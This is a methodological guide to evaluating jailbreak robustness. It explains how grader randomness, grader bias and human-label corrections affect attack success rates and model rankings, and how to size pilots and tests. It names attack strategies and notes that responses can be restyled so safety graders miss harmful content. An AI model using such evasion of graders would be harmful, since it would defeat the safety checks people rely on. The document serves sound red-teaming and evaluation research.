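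Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and grader, but the order of the attacks stayed the same. The drop disappeared when the grader ran at temperature zero, so it came entirely from randomness in the grading. Raising the grader's temperature from zero to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, occurred under the ten-verdict rule. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which says that a higher grader temperature inflates the ASR.

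Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts overstate attack success. Their rule can also understate it, because a grader that correctly flags a harmful response 90% of the time, with independent errors, will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Running the grader at temperature zero removes most of the randomness without making the standard stricter, though a repeatable verdict can still be wrong.

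The finding that the order holds is weak evidence about model rankings because it concerns attacks more than models and may rest on very few prompts. The main text describes an evaluation set of only ten, but an appendix contradicts this by basing the confidence intervals on 1,000. With ten prompts, one changed verdict can move the ASR by 10 points, and running five seeds doesn't add prompts. The results also suggest that the choice of grader could affect a ranking of models. The larger grader gave lower ASRs than the smaller one, and the difference grew with the size of the target model, reaching 20 points for the largest.

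## Choose the graders and measure their errors

A ranking can change with the grader for three reasons, which need different remedies. A grader may grade the same response differently the second time, two graders may disagree, or all the graders may share a bias. Adding graders reduces the error from disagreement and averages out each grader's inconsistency. Adding requests also averages out that inconsistency. Neither removes a shared bias, which only human labels can reveal.

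### Contradiction, disagreement and shared bias

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had graders judge whether records of AI agents at work were safe or unsafe. When the researchers reran identical prompts at temperature zero, 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of verdicts on the same record differed, depending on the grader. This noise is part of the *e* component of the variance, so it matters little in a large test.

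Graders disagreed with each other much more often, with pairs giving the same verdict on only 63% to 88% of the records. Only the part of this disagreement that differs between target models can change a ranking. In a large test, that part is mainly *mg*, which shrinks only when more graders are added.

The wording of a grader's instructions can also change its verdicts. Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions in a safety policy to a separate section, after three annotators had agreed that the meaning stayed the same. The share of verdicts that one grader changed was then 9.1 percentage points higher than on identical reruns. A larger grader, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such increase. A tester should therefore settle the wording before the test and use it for every target model. If the claim treats graders as random, the panel should vary in its instructions as well as in its underlying models.

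A consistent grader can still be wrong, so *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency and agreement with people separately. Different graders can also make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured each grader's accuracy on the responses that all the others had misjudged. For three of the four graders, accuracy was between 17% and 30% on these responses, compared with between 51% and 59% overall. If the graders' errors were unrelated, each grader's accuracy would have been about the same on both. On some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, so a majority vote would usually have been wrong too.

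### How uneven errors reverse a ranking

Two numbers describe a grader's errors on one target model. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of harmful responses that the grader marks as harmful. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 95% on models A and B, but a false-positive rate of 5% on A and 12% on B. The table shows how it would mark 1,000 responses from each model.

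| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 200 | 150 |
| Harmful responses that the grader flags | 190 | 142.5 |
| Harmless responses that the grader flags | 40 | 102 |
| All flagged responses | 230 | 244.5 |
| True ASR | 20% | 15% |
| Observed ASR | 23.0% | 24.5% |

B is safer but ranks as weaker. In general:

observed ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

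This is *differential grader error*, in which the grader's error rate differs between target models and can reverse their order. More requests make the reversal more likely. The test has a 78% chance of putting B behind A with 1,000 separate requests per model, and a 99% chance with 10,000.

If the error rates were the same for both models, the grader would still rank them in the right order. The measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by *Youden's J*, which is the grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. A grader with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% has a J of 0.5, so it halves every gap, and the tester would need roughly four times as many requests to detect the same true gap.

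False positives matter most when the models are resistant, because nearly all their responses are harmless. If two models have true ASRs of 2% and 1%, false-positive rates of 5% on the first and 6% on the second are enough to reverse their ranking. Missed harmful responses matter more when the ASRs are high.

A grader's error rate can differ between models because models write differently. *Know Thy Judge* found that changing only the style of a response could raise the share of harmful responses that a safety grader misses by up to 24 percentage points. A grader may therefore have a different error rate on a model that hedges or adds warnings than on one that answers bluntly, even when both give the same information.

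### What human checks have found

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders' verdicts with human labels on the same 596 responses, which came from the validation set of HarmBench's classifier. Three annotators had labeled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One grader was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to label responses. The other three were small general-purpose models following short instructions.

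The classifier's precision, the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful, was 0.835, and its recall was 0.974. Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the 596 responses were harmful. The false-positive rates and ASRs in the table are calculated from these numbers.

| Grader | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | ASR on the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
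| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The classifier is by far the best of the four, but for a resistant model, most of the successes it counted would still be false positives. If the true ASR were 1%, the measured ASR would be about 17%. The low sensitivities of the general-purpose graders are probably weak evidence about stronger graders, since the largest had 7 billion parameters and Gao did not tune the instructions. Gao also showed that responses can be changed so that graders label them safe even though their harmful content is the same.

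*A Coin Flip for Safety* concluded that automated graders do little better than chance on jailbreak responses. It tested five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were undisguised requests sent repeatedly, rewriting by another model, random changes to the text with many tries, and two kinds of gradient-based search, one of them guided by a grader's verdicts. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

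To compare the graders, the researchers balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%. A grader's accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier scored as low as 45% on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on those from the larger Gemma model. The JailJudge grader did best on Llama's responses to ordinary gradient-based search, but worse than chance when the search had used a grader's verdicts. Averaged over graders, accuracy was slightly lower on responses from the smaller models.

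The same classifier is 90% accurate in Gao's data and close to guessing here, probably in large part because of how the responses were chosen. An automated grader based on StrongREJECT first checked every response, and people labeled only those it flagged. This saved a lot of labeling, because most responses to failed attacks are plain refusals. But it also removed the easy cases, and the only harmless responses left were ones the automated grader had wrongly flagged.

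Suppose a test produces 900 harmless responses and the filtering grader wrongly flags 90 of them. A second grader also flags half of those 90, but only 1% of the other 810. Its false-positive rate is 50% among the responses the first grader flagged and about 6% over the whole test. The "coin flip" therefore describes contested responses, not a typical jailbreak test. Gao's sample has the opposite weakness, because a classifier is likely to do well on its own validation set. A tester can expect error rates between the two.

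Because of the filter, nobody labeled the responses that the StrongREJECT grader passed as safe. The data therefore also can't be used to measure how often the grader missed harmful responses, or whether it missed them more often for some models than for others.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but out of 6,642 responses, those counts are 22% harmful and 78% harmless. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm. If so, nearly four in five of the responses that the filtering grader flagged were false alarms.

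Errors on that scale can change published results. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack that used random changes and many tries had the highest ASR before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The order of target models could also change if a grader misgrades one model's refusals more often than another's.

The researchers also propose a subset of 41 requests that graders judge more reliably, with an average accuracy of 70%. They chose these requests based on the graders' accuracy on the same data, so accuracy would probably be lower on new responses. A ranking based on the subset also covers only harms that are easy to recognize.

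### More graders, rotation and written criteria

Having five graders read every response costs five times as much as having one. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose rotating them instead, so that each grader reads an equal share of the responses. They compared three ways of spending a fixed number of verdicts per request. Leaving aside variation between requests, the error variance is proportional to:

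- **Every grader reads every response:** K × σ²s + σ²e
- **A randomly chosen grader reads each response:** σ²s + σ²g + σ²e
- **The graders take turns:** σ²s + σ²e

K is the number of graders, σ²s is the variance between a model's responses to one request, σ²g is the variance of the graders' biases toward that model, and σ²e is the remaining noise. Rotating graders across responses is better than having every grader read the same response, which uses up verdicts that could have gone to new responses, or assigning graders at random, which gives some graders more responses than others.

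Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, with three target models and five graders. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the three expressions come to 2.8, 2.7 and 1.8. A single grader's bias varied by up to 1.7 points between models on a ten-point scale, and leading models are often less than half a point apart. Three of the graders were also target models. When Qwen was the only grader, it gave its own answers the highest average score, while the other graders together ranked them last. The panel should therefore exclude any model being ranked.

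For a jailbreak ranking, the same grader should read model A's and model B's responses to an attack prompt, so that differences in strictness between graders cancel. The table applies rotation to the invented components from earlier sections, with one response per attack prompt.

| Design | Responses per model | Verdicts per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, one attack, one grader | 100 | 100 | 0.475 |
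| Same, five graders read everything | 100 | 500 | 0.55 |
| Same, five graders in rotation | 100 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 20 requests, five attacks, one grader | 100 | 100 | 0.63 |
| Same, five graders in rotation | 100 | 100 | 0.72 |

Rotation gives nearly all the benefit of five graders for the same amount of grading as one. In the last row, the tester arranges the rotation so that every grader reads each request once and handles every attack equally often.

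Rotation does not remove an error that the whole panel shares. Zhu and colleagues say it eliminates bias, but they define each grader's bias as its distance from the panel's average. If the whole panel is too harsh on one model, that average is too harsh as well.

Graders also disagree because their instructions are vague. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies in *GuidedBench* and found that the evaluation systems lacked criteria for individual requests. They wrote guidelines for each request describing what a harmful answer would have to contain, and the variance between graders fell by at least 76%. If that reduction applied equally to every interaction between models and graders, it would raise the coefficient in the first row of the table from 0.475 to 0.54, the same value as rotating five graders gives. The gain would be smaller if the guidelines mainly made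 all the graders equally strict.

Detailed criteria can also reduce real errors, because they make a grader less likely to count an empty or off-topic answer as a success. But lower variance shows only that the graders agree more, and a mistake in the criteria would mislead all of them.

### Correcting the scores with human labels

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both recommend correcting the reported ASR by multiplying it by the grader's precision. In the example above, the grader's precision is 82.6% on model A (190 of 230) and 58.3% on model B (142.5 of 244.5). The corrected ASRs are 19.0% for model A and 14.3% for model B, which rank the models correctly.

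The correction removes false alarms but not missed harm, so it estimates sensitivity × true ASR. Two models with the same true ASR will still get different scores if the grader misses more of one model's harmful responses. The correction doesn't help much with Gao's general-purpose graders, whose main fault is low sensitivity.

Precision measured on one model also cannot be applied to another, because it depends on the share of responses that are harmful, even when the grader's error rates stay the same. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, precision is 83% for a model with a true ASR of 20% but only 28% for one with a true ASR of 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that corrections that rely on precision become biased when the labeled responses and the test responses have different true rates.

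Lee and colleagues prefer to solve the formula for the observed ASR backwards:

true ASR = (observed ASR − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a classic way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For model A it gives (23.0 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 20%. For model B it gives (24.45 − 12) / (95 − 12), or 15%. The estimator stays valid when the share of harmful responses differs between the labeled set and the test set, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

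Because of that condition, testers are tempted to label only one model's responses and reuse the grader's error rates for every other model. If the tester corrects B's ASR with the error rates measured on A's responses, the result is 21.6%, and B still ranks behind A.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data on knowledge questions. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error.

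Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. When J is close to zero, the grader's verdicts contain almost no information, so it makes sense to find a better grader.

A quick check that a grader's error rates are equal for two models is not enough to justify using the same rates to correct both models' scores. On math questions, Fiedler found no significant difference between the two models' J values, yet using the same correction for both still produced a confident gap between models that were practically tied. Small checks can also miss real differences. With 50 human-confirmed harmless responses from each model, the chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 12% is about one in four. Raising that chance to the usual 80% takes about 245 such responses from each model.

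### How many human labels each model needs

Labels add their own uncertainty. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues give the variance of one model's corrected ASR, which in the terms used here is:

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + T² × S(1 − S)/m₁] / J²

P is the observed ASR, T the corrected ASR, F the false-positive rate and S the sensitivity. The automated grader reads n responses, and people confirm m₀ responses as harmless and m₁ as harmful. Raising n shrinks only the first term, so beyond some point precision depends entirely on the human labels.

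The next table shows how many labels per model give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the same two models, whose true ASRs are 20% and 15%. Every row except the first assumes that the automated grader has graded so many responses that only the labels limit precision.

| Method | Human labels per model |
|---|---|
| People grade every response, both models get the same requests | 463 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, labels drawn at random | 625 |
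| PPI++, labels drawn at random | 345 |
| Labels split equally between flagged and unflagged responses | 220 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs more labels than human grading alone. The comparison slightly favors human grading, because the 463 relies on shared requests and the other rows don't account for them. Even so, correction isn't always worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for their correction to beat human labels alone.

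PPI++ starts from the human-labeled ASR and adjusts it by comparing the grader's verdicts on the labeled sample with its verdicts on the whole test. It gives the grader less weight when its verdicts match the human labels less closely, which limits the error a poor grader can add. Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods compared, although it overstated the gap on the biology questions. It requires human labels on responses from the same model and of the same kind as those in the test.

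The last row extends the precision correction by labeling some unflagged responses as well:

true ASR = share flagged × share of those that are harmful + share unflagged × share of those that are harmful

For model B this is 24.45% × 58.3% + 75.55% × 1.0%, or 15%. This method needs fewer labels because it concentrates them on the flagged responses, where the grader is most often wrong. It also doesn't rely on error rates measured elsewhere, provided the tester chooses the responses to label at random within each group, separately for every target model.

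The 220 labels per model are a minimum. The number rises to about 250 with 5,000 automatically graded responses per model, and to about 310 with 2,000. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many labels. Ten target models would need 2,500 to 3,100 labels in total to detect a five-point gap, less than half the number that people produced for the four models in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

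For a test of a few hundred requests under one attack, people might as well grade every response. Correction becomes worthwhile when several attacks produce thousands of responses per model.

The ASR of a resistant model is harder to measure. Suppose a model has a true ASR of 5%, the grader is as accurate as the HarmBench classifier was in Gao's data, and the tester wants a margin of error of 2 points. The tester would need to label about 460 responses using human labels alone, about 370 with PPI++ and about 1,870 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The split design would in theory need only about 160, but only one in 600 unflagged responses would be harmful, so a sample of 80 would probably contain none. Even then, almost 4% of unflagged responses could be harmful, which could add 3 points to the ASR. The tester would need to label at least 240 unflagged responses to reduce that uncertainty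 to 1 point.

All these calculations assume that the human verdict is correct. When Gao had two annotators label 80 responses independently, they disagreed about five, and in two of those cases the dissenting annotator had been misled in the same way as the automated graders. Two people should therefore label each response without seeing each other's verdicts or the name of the target model, and a third should settle disagreements. If annotators can see the name, one who expects a particular developer's model to be safer could bias the labels, which are meant to remove bias.

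## Run a pilot and estimate the variance components

The tester runs a *pilot*, a small G-study, to estimate the variance components, which measure how much a ranking depends on the choice of requests, attacks and graders. Most of the components in the examples so far were invented, and human labels show only whether the graders are right.

### Design the pilot

The pilot should be fully crossed, with every grader reading every response. A pilot with eight models, 30 requests, five attack strategies, two responses per attack prompt and three graders produces 2,400 responses and 7,200 verdicts.

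A pilot needs at least two responses per attack prompt, but not many more. With only one, as the Stanford AIMS Lab explains, a model's real weakness to a particular prompt can't be distinguished from a chance result. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) drew 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how reliably they ranked the prompts against each model. The reliability ranged from 0.909 to 0.990, depending on the model. The same reliability formula gives roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for two responses per prompt. For some models that is too low to identify the most dangerous prompts, but a pilot only has to estimate the average amount of variation across all prompts.

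Rotating the graders saves money in the main test, but in a pilot it would leave each response with only one verdict, so the tester could not tell an unusual response from an unusual verdict.

The pilot's requests, attacks and graders should come from the same sources as those in the main test, and its models should be about as resistant as the ones in the ranking. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Solomon Messing, April 2026) simulated the effect of a mismatch between models. When variance components from models with little noise were used to predict the precision of a test on noisier models, the predictions were off by 55% to 59%. Predictions from noisier models to less noisy ones were off by 127% to 154%. The advice about what to add first was wrong in only 9% to 13% of cases.

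### Work out the components from mean squares

The table shows invented ASRs, in percent, for a pilot with four models, three attack strategies and two graders (G1 and G2). Each figure is an average over the same 100 requests, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Model | Role-play, G1 | Role-play, G2 | Translation, G1 | Translation, G2 | Persuasion, G1 | Persuasion, G2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
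| A | 34 | 22 | 14 | 10 | 15 | 13 | 18 |
| B | 24 | 24 | 31 | 29 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| C | 44 | 40 | 44 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 34 |
| D | 54 | 46 | 39 | 37 | 39 | 37 | 42 |

A *mean square* is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. A ranking needs four of them:

1. **Models.** The models' averages lie 12, 4, 4 and 12 points from the overall average of 30, and the squares of these distances add up to 320. Multiply by the six figures per model and divide by 3 (one less than the number of models) to get 640.
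2. **Model by attack.** Average the two graders, which leaves 12 figures. From each, subtract the model's average and the attack's average, then add the overall average. For model C under persuasion this gives 20 − 34 − 24 + 30 = −8. The 12 squares add up to 280. Multiply by the two graders and divide by 6, which is (4 − 1) × (3 − 1), to get 93.3.
3. **Model by grader.** Average the three attacks instead and do the same. The eight squares add up to 4. Multiply by the three attacks and divide by 3 to get 4.0.
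4. **Remainder.** From each of the 24 original figures, subtract everything that the averages for models, attacks, graders and pairs of these predict. The squares of what is left add up to 44. Divide by 6 to get 7.3.

Each mean square except the last mixes several variance components. The mean square for models, for example, is large if the models really differ, but it also grows if attacks or graders affect some models more than others. Statistical theory gives the expected mixture, so the tester can solve for the components by starting at the bottom of the next table and working up. All the numbers are in squared percentage points.

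| Source | Mean square | Expected mixture | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 640 | 6σ²m + 2σ²ma + 3σ²mg + remainder | 91.7 |
| Model by attack | 93.3 | 2σ²ma + remainder | 43.0 |
| Model by grader | 4.0 | 3σ²mg + remainder | −1.1 |
| Remainder | 7.3 | remainder | 7.3 |

The models' universe scores have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points (the square root of 91.7). Changing the attack typically moves a model 6.6 points relative to the others, enough to make B look safest under role-play even though A is safest overall.

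The four averages in the first table have a variance of 106.7, of which an estimated 91.7 comes from differences between the models and 15 from error. Readers who use the spread of published scores to judge how much models differ will therefore overestimate the differences, especially if the test was small.

Averaging over requests mixes the request components into the other variance components. With the hypothetical components from earlier sections, requests and sampled responses would contribute about 6 of the 43 for the model-by-attack component. Analyzing the individual verdicts avoids this.

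### Check negative and zero estimates

A variance can't be negative, but the estimate for graders is −1.1. This happens when the true component is small, the pilot has few conditions, and chance makes one mean square smaller than the remainder. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero and report the change. The open-source code in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero automatically, so a user who sees a zero can't tell how far below zero the estimate was. A large negative value is worth investigating because it may come from a coding mistake or a wrong description of the design.

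The estimate of zero for σ²mg is based on only three independent comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from zero to about 16. Graders could therefore still be shifting individual models by about 4 points relative to the others, so this pilot doesn't show that one grader is enough. The tester can repeat the planning calculation with 16 in place of zero to see whether the recommended test changes.

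If the data contain only one response per cell, AIMS Foundations' code reports the residual noise as unidentifiable but labels the interaction as identifiable, even though the interaction estimate includes all the noise. A tester who uses that estimate for planning would wrongly conclude that sampling more responses cannot help.

### Fit a mixed model to the full pilot

Mean squares are simple when every cell is full. Real pilots lose data, for instance when an attack crashes on one model, and a *mixed model* copes better with gaps. It estimates all the components together by searching for the values that best explain the data. Messing uses a standard version, restricted maximum likelihood, from the lme4 package for the statistical language R. Adapted to the variance model for a jailbreak ranking, the formula is:

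```
harmful ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|request) + (1|attack) + (1|grader)
  + (1|model:request) + (1|model:attack) + (1|model:grader)
  + (1|request:attack) + (1|request:grader) + (1|attack:grader)
  + (1|model:request:attack) + (1|model:request:grader)
  + (1|model:attack:grader) + (1|request:attack:grader)
  + (1|model:request:attack:response)
```

Each bracket specifies one variance component. The data must have one row per verdict, and the last bracket groups verdicts about the same response.

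A small pilot may not have enough data to estimate so many terms. The Stanford AIMS Lab advises keeping a term if it changes the conclusion, such as the reliability figure or the ranking, and not merely because it is statistically significant. The standard test of whether a single component is zero also gives a p-value about twice as large as it should be, because a variance cannot be negative.

Ready-made tools may be built for a purpose other than ranking models. The R package aiEvalR, described in *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, treats tasks as the things to tell apart and the AI model as a source of error, which suits someone who wants a dependable score for each task. To rank models, the tester has to swap the two roles, or the differences between models will count as error.

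### Choose the probability or the log-odds scale

The verdicts are yes or no, so the tester can analyze them as probabilities or as log-odds (*logits*). The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 40% to 42% adds 0.08 to the log-odds, whereas going from 1% to 3% adds 1.12.

The probability scale is better for planning because its components are in the same units as the ASR and can be used directly in the formula for relative error. Messing considers this scale adequate when success rates are between about 30% and 70%, and recommends checking the results on the log-odds scale when rates are extreme.

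The log-odds scale can show whether a model-by-attack interaction affects how models rank, because an attack that multiplies every model's odds of complying by the same amount produces no interaction on that scale. If the model-by-attack component is large in probabilities but close to zero in log-odds, attacks change the gaps between models' compliance rates but not the models' order.

The choice of scale can greatly change each component's share of the variance. In Messing's safety data, disagreement between graders about particular items made up 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% on the log-odds scale, while residual noise fell from 28.5% to 1.8%. This disagreement was the largest component on both scales, but neither percentage is a fixed property of the graders.

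A tester shouldn't reuse variance components estimated on the probability scale when the attack success rate (ASR) is very different. The total variance of a yes-or-no verdict is 0.16 when the ASR is 20% and about 0.02 when it is 2%, so components from a pilot on easily jailbroken models will not fit a test of more resistant ones.

### Messing's study of safety grading

Messing, of New York University and MLCommons, which produces the AILuminate safety benchmark, ran the most complete published study of this kind. The study used 36 AILuminate prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories such as hate speech and violent crime. Four models responded to each prompt: Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 items, each a prompt paired with one model's response.

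Three graders (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then judged every item as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five grading instruction wordings and three temperatures. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

Disagreement among graders about particular items accounted for 43.9% of the variance, the wording of the instruction for about 4%, and temperature for even less. The graders agreed on most items and disagreed on a few borderline ones, such as refusals that may or may not have been adequate. Leaving out each grader in turn kept the share from disagreement between 33% and 45%, so no single unusual grader was responsible. Messing acknowledges that the figure for wording is probably too low, because a language model wrote the variants and they may resemble one another more than instructions by different people would.

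Messing also calculated what each improvement would buy, starting from 141 items with one wording, one grader and no repeats:

| Design | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one grader, no repeats | 1× | Baseline |
| Three wordings, three graders, no repeats | 9× | 49% lower |
| Five wordings, three graders, eight repeats | 120× | A further 3% lower |

Almost all the benefit came from the first few graders and wordings, and the repeats added almost nothing. Compared with the full design, using a single grader would raise the variance of the overall safe rate by 106%, and doubling the number of items would lower it by 38.7%.

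Replacing the original graders, which included the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, with stronger ones did not remove the disagreement. When Messing repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, their disagreement about items made up 60.6% of the variance, compared with 23.8% for the original three graders in the same check and 28.3% for three open-weight ones. The original graders' share was 43.9% in the main analysis, so the exact share seems to depend heavily on the details of the study.

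Standard confidence intervals ignore the variation that comes from the choice of wording, grader and temperature. In the safety data, the usual standard error was 43% too small, and 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time. A separate simulation, with variances that Messing had adjusted to make the effect easy to see, showed why adding items doesn't help. With one wording, one grader and one temperature, the intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. The choice of grader had shifted the estimate by a fixed amount, so adding items narrowed the interval around the wrong number. Averaging over three wordings raised coverage to about 52%, and also averaging over three graders raised it to about 84%. Coverage reached the intended level only when the test varied temperature too.

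The main source of error differed in Messing's other data. On MMLU, a knowledge test, it was differences between questions, and allocating the same budget according to the estimated variance components halved the error. A study of 50 responses about state institutions compared grading set-ups with nine human raters. A single set-up agreed with the majority of the raters 76.3% of the time on average, and between 66% and 84% depending on the set-up. Averaging over graders and temperatures gave 80% agreement and outperformed 73% of the single set-ups.

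A developer can also choose a flattering result when the variance is unmeasured. In a simulation based on the safety data, a developer who tried ten set-ups and published the best one gained about 6 percentage points, more than the gap between many neighboring models.

### Why these shares do not carry over to a jailbreak ranking

Messing studied how precisely a test measures an overall safe rate, not how reliably it ranks models. The study treated items, rather than target models, as the things to measure. Each item combines a request with one model's response, so the 43.9% combines the effects of graders that are harsher on certain models, graders that are harsher on certain requests, and graders that react to particular combinations of the two. Harshness on certain requests cancels out when every model gets the same requests, but harshness on certain models can reverse a ranking. Messing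 notes that the analysis does not capture interactions between the target model and the grader. All four models answered the same prompts, so a reanalysis could separate these interactions, but the estimate would be rough with only four models.

The study also didn't vary the attack, so its data can't be used to estimate the model-by-attack component. Each model gave only one response to each prompt, and the eight repeats only regraded that response, so the data don't capture how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. In addition, 94% of the responses were safe. A jailbreak test in which attacks often succeed would contain far more partly harmful responses, and graders might disagree about those more or less than they did here. In such a test, a few different graders would probably still help more than many repeats from one.

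No published jailbreak study seems to cross all five factors: models, requests, attack strategies, sampled responses and graders. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, with eight attacks, three models and three grading methods on the same requests, but they studied repeated sampling in a separate experiment. In that experiment, drawing 100 responses to each undisguised request produced a 100% ASR under keyword matching and 50% under the Qwen3 grader, which suggests that the effect of sampling depends on the grader. Monteuuis and colleagues varied models, attacks, seeds and two sizes of one grader in *The Great Pretender* (2026), possibly with only ten prompts. Maple and colleagues covered many settings of two attacks on three models, with a single grader. Until someone publishes a study that crosses all five factors, testers have no standard variance components to use and need to run their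 own pilot.

### How large the pilot should be

Messing's advice on pilot size has three levels:

- **To find the largest component**, use at least 30 items, two wordings and three repeats, or 180 calls.
- **To get usable estimates**, use at least three wordings and five repeats. In simulations this kept the bias in the wording component below 4%.
- **To get confidence intervals that are about right**, also use at least two graders on some of the items.

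These small pilots seem to be a good guide to what to add. In simulations under standard conditions, the method identified the most useful change to the design 98% of the time. It did little better than chance when adding wordings and adding repeats would have helped about equally, but in that case a wrong choice makes little difference. On real data, a small sample led to the same broad recommendations as a run 4.5 times as large.

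The sizes of the components are less certain. With only three conditions of a facet, the 95% intervals contained the true value 80% to 90% of the time. Messing recommends a *parametric bootstrap*, in which software generates many artificial datasets from the fitted model, analyzes each one, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. The simulations also left out success rates below 10% or above 90%, which are common in tests of resistant models and occur in Messing's own safety data.

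In a pilot for a jailbreak ranking, the 30 items are 30 requests, and the pilot also needs several attack strategies. Three attacks are enough to detect a large model-by-attack variance component, but five or more from different categories give a better estimate of its size.

### Few models give a poor estimate of their spread

The number of target models limits how well a pilot can estimate σ²m, but Messing's advice does not cover that number. Even if a pilot measured every model's universe score perfectly, a handful of models could by chance be unusually alike or different. The table shows the 95% interval for σ²m as a multiple of its estimate, assuming normally distributed universe scores.

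| Models in the pilot | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 1.6 |

Suppose eight models have an estimated standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The true figure for models of this kind could be from about 5 to 16. More requests, attacks or graders would not narrow this range, and the range from a real pilot would be even wider because a pilot also measures each model with error.

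This uncertainty also affects the generalizability coefficient. If a pilot with eight models gives a coefficient of 0.80, the interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, even if the tester knows the error variance exactly. AIMS Foundations' code calculates intervals by repeatedly drawing models at random from those in the data, and such intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only eight models to draw from.

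The error components are easier to estimate because they rest on more comparisons. With eight models and five attacks, the interval for the model-by-attack mean square runs from 0.63 to 1.8 times the estimate. With three graders, the interval for the model-by-grader mean square runs from 0.54 to 2.5 times the estimate. Ranking a few named models also doesn't require σ²m. A tester with few models should therefore plan the main test around the error in percentage points and treat any coefficient as a rough guide.

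## Work out the test size and report which models are separated

After estimating the variance components, the tester can run the D-study. The calculations here use the invented components from the earlier worked example, with an average ASR of about 20%, and assume normally distributed errors.

### The chance of putting two models in the wrong order

If two models' true ASRs differ by 10 percentage points, the gap measured in a test will be larger or smaller than 10 points because each model's score has its own relative error. The variance of the measured gap is therefore twice the relative error variance. The test ranks the models in the wrong order when the error in the gap is larger than the true gap and in the opposite direction.

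For a test with 100 requests, ten attack strategies, three graders who read everything and one response per attack prompt, the relative error variance is:

| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mp | 0.010 / 100 | 0.000100 |
| ma | 0.004 / 10 | 0.000400 |
| mg | 0.001 / 3 | 0.000333 |
| mpa | 0.020 / 1,000 | 0.000020 |
| mpg | 0.008 / 300 | 0.000027 |
| mag | 0.001 / 30 | 0.000033 |
| s | 0.040 / 1,000 | 0.000040 |
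| e | 0.030 / 3,000 | 0.000010 |
| **Total** | | **0.000963** |

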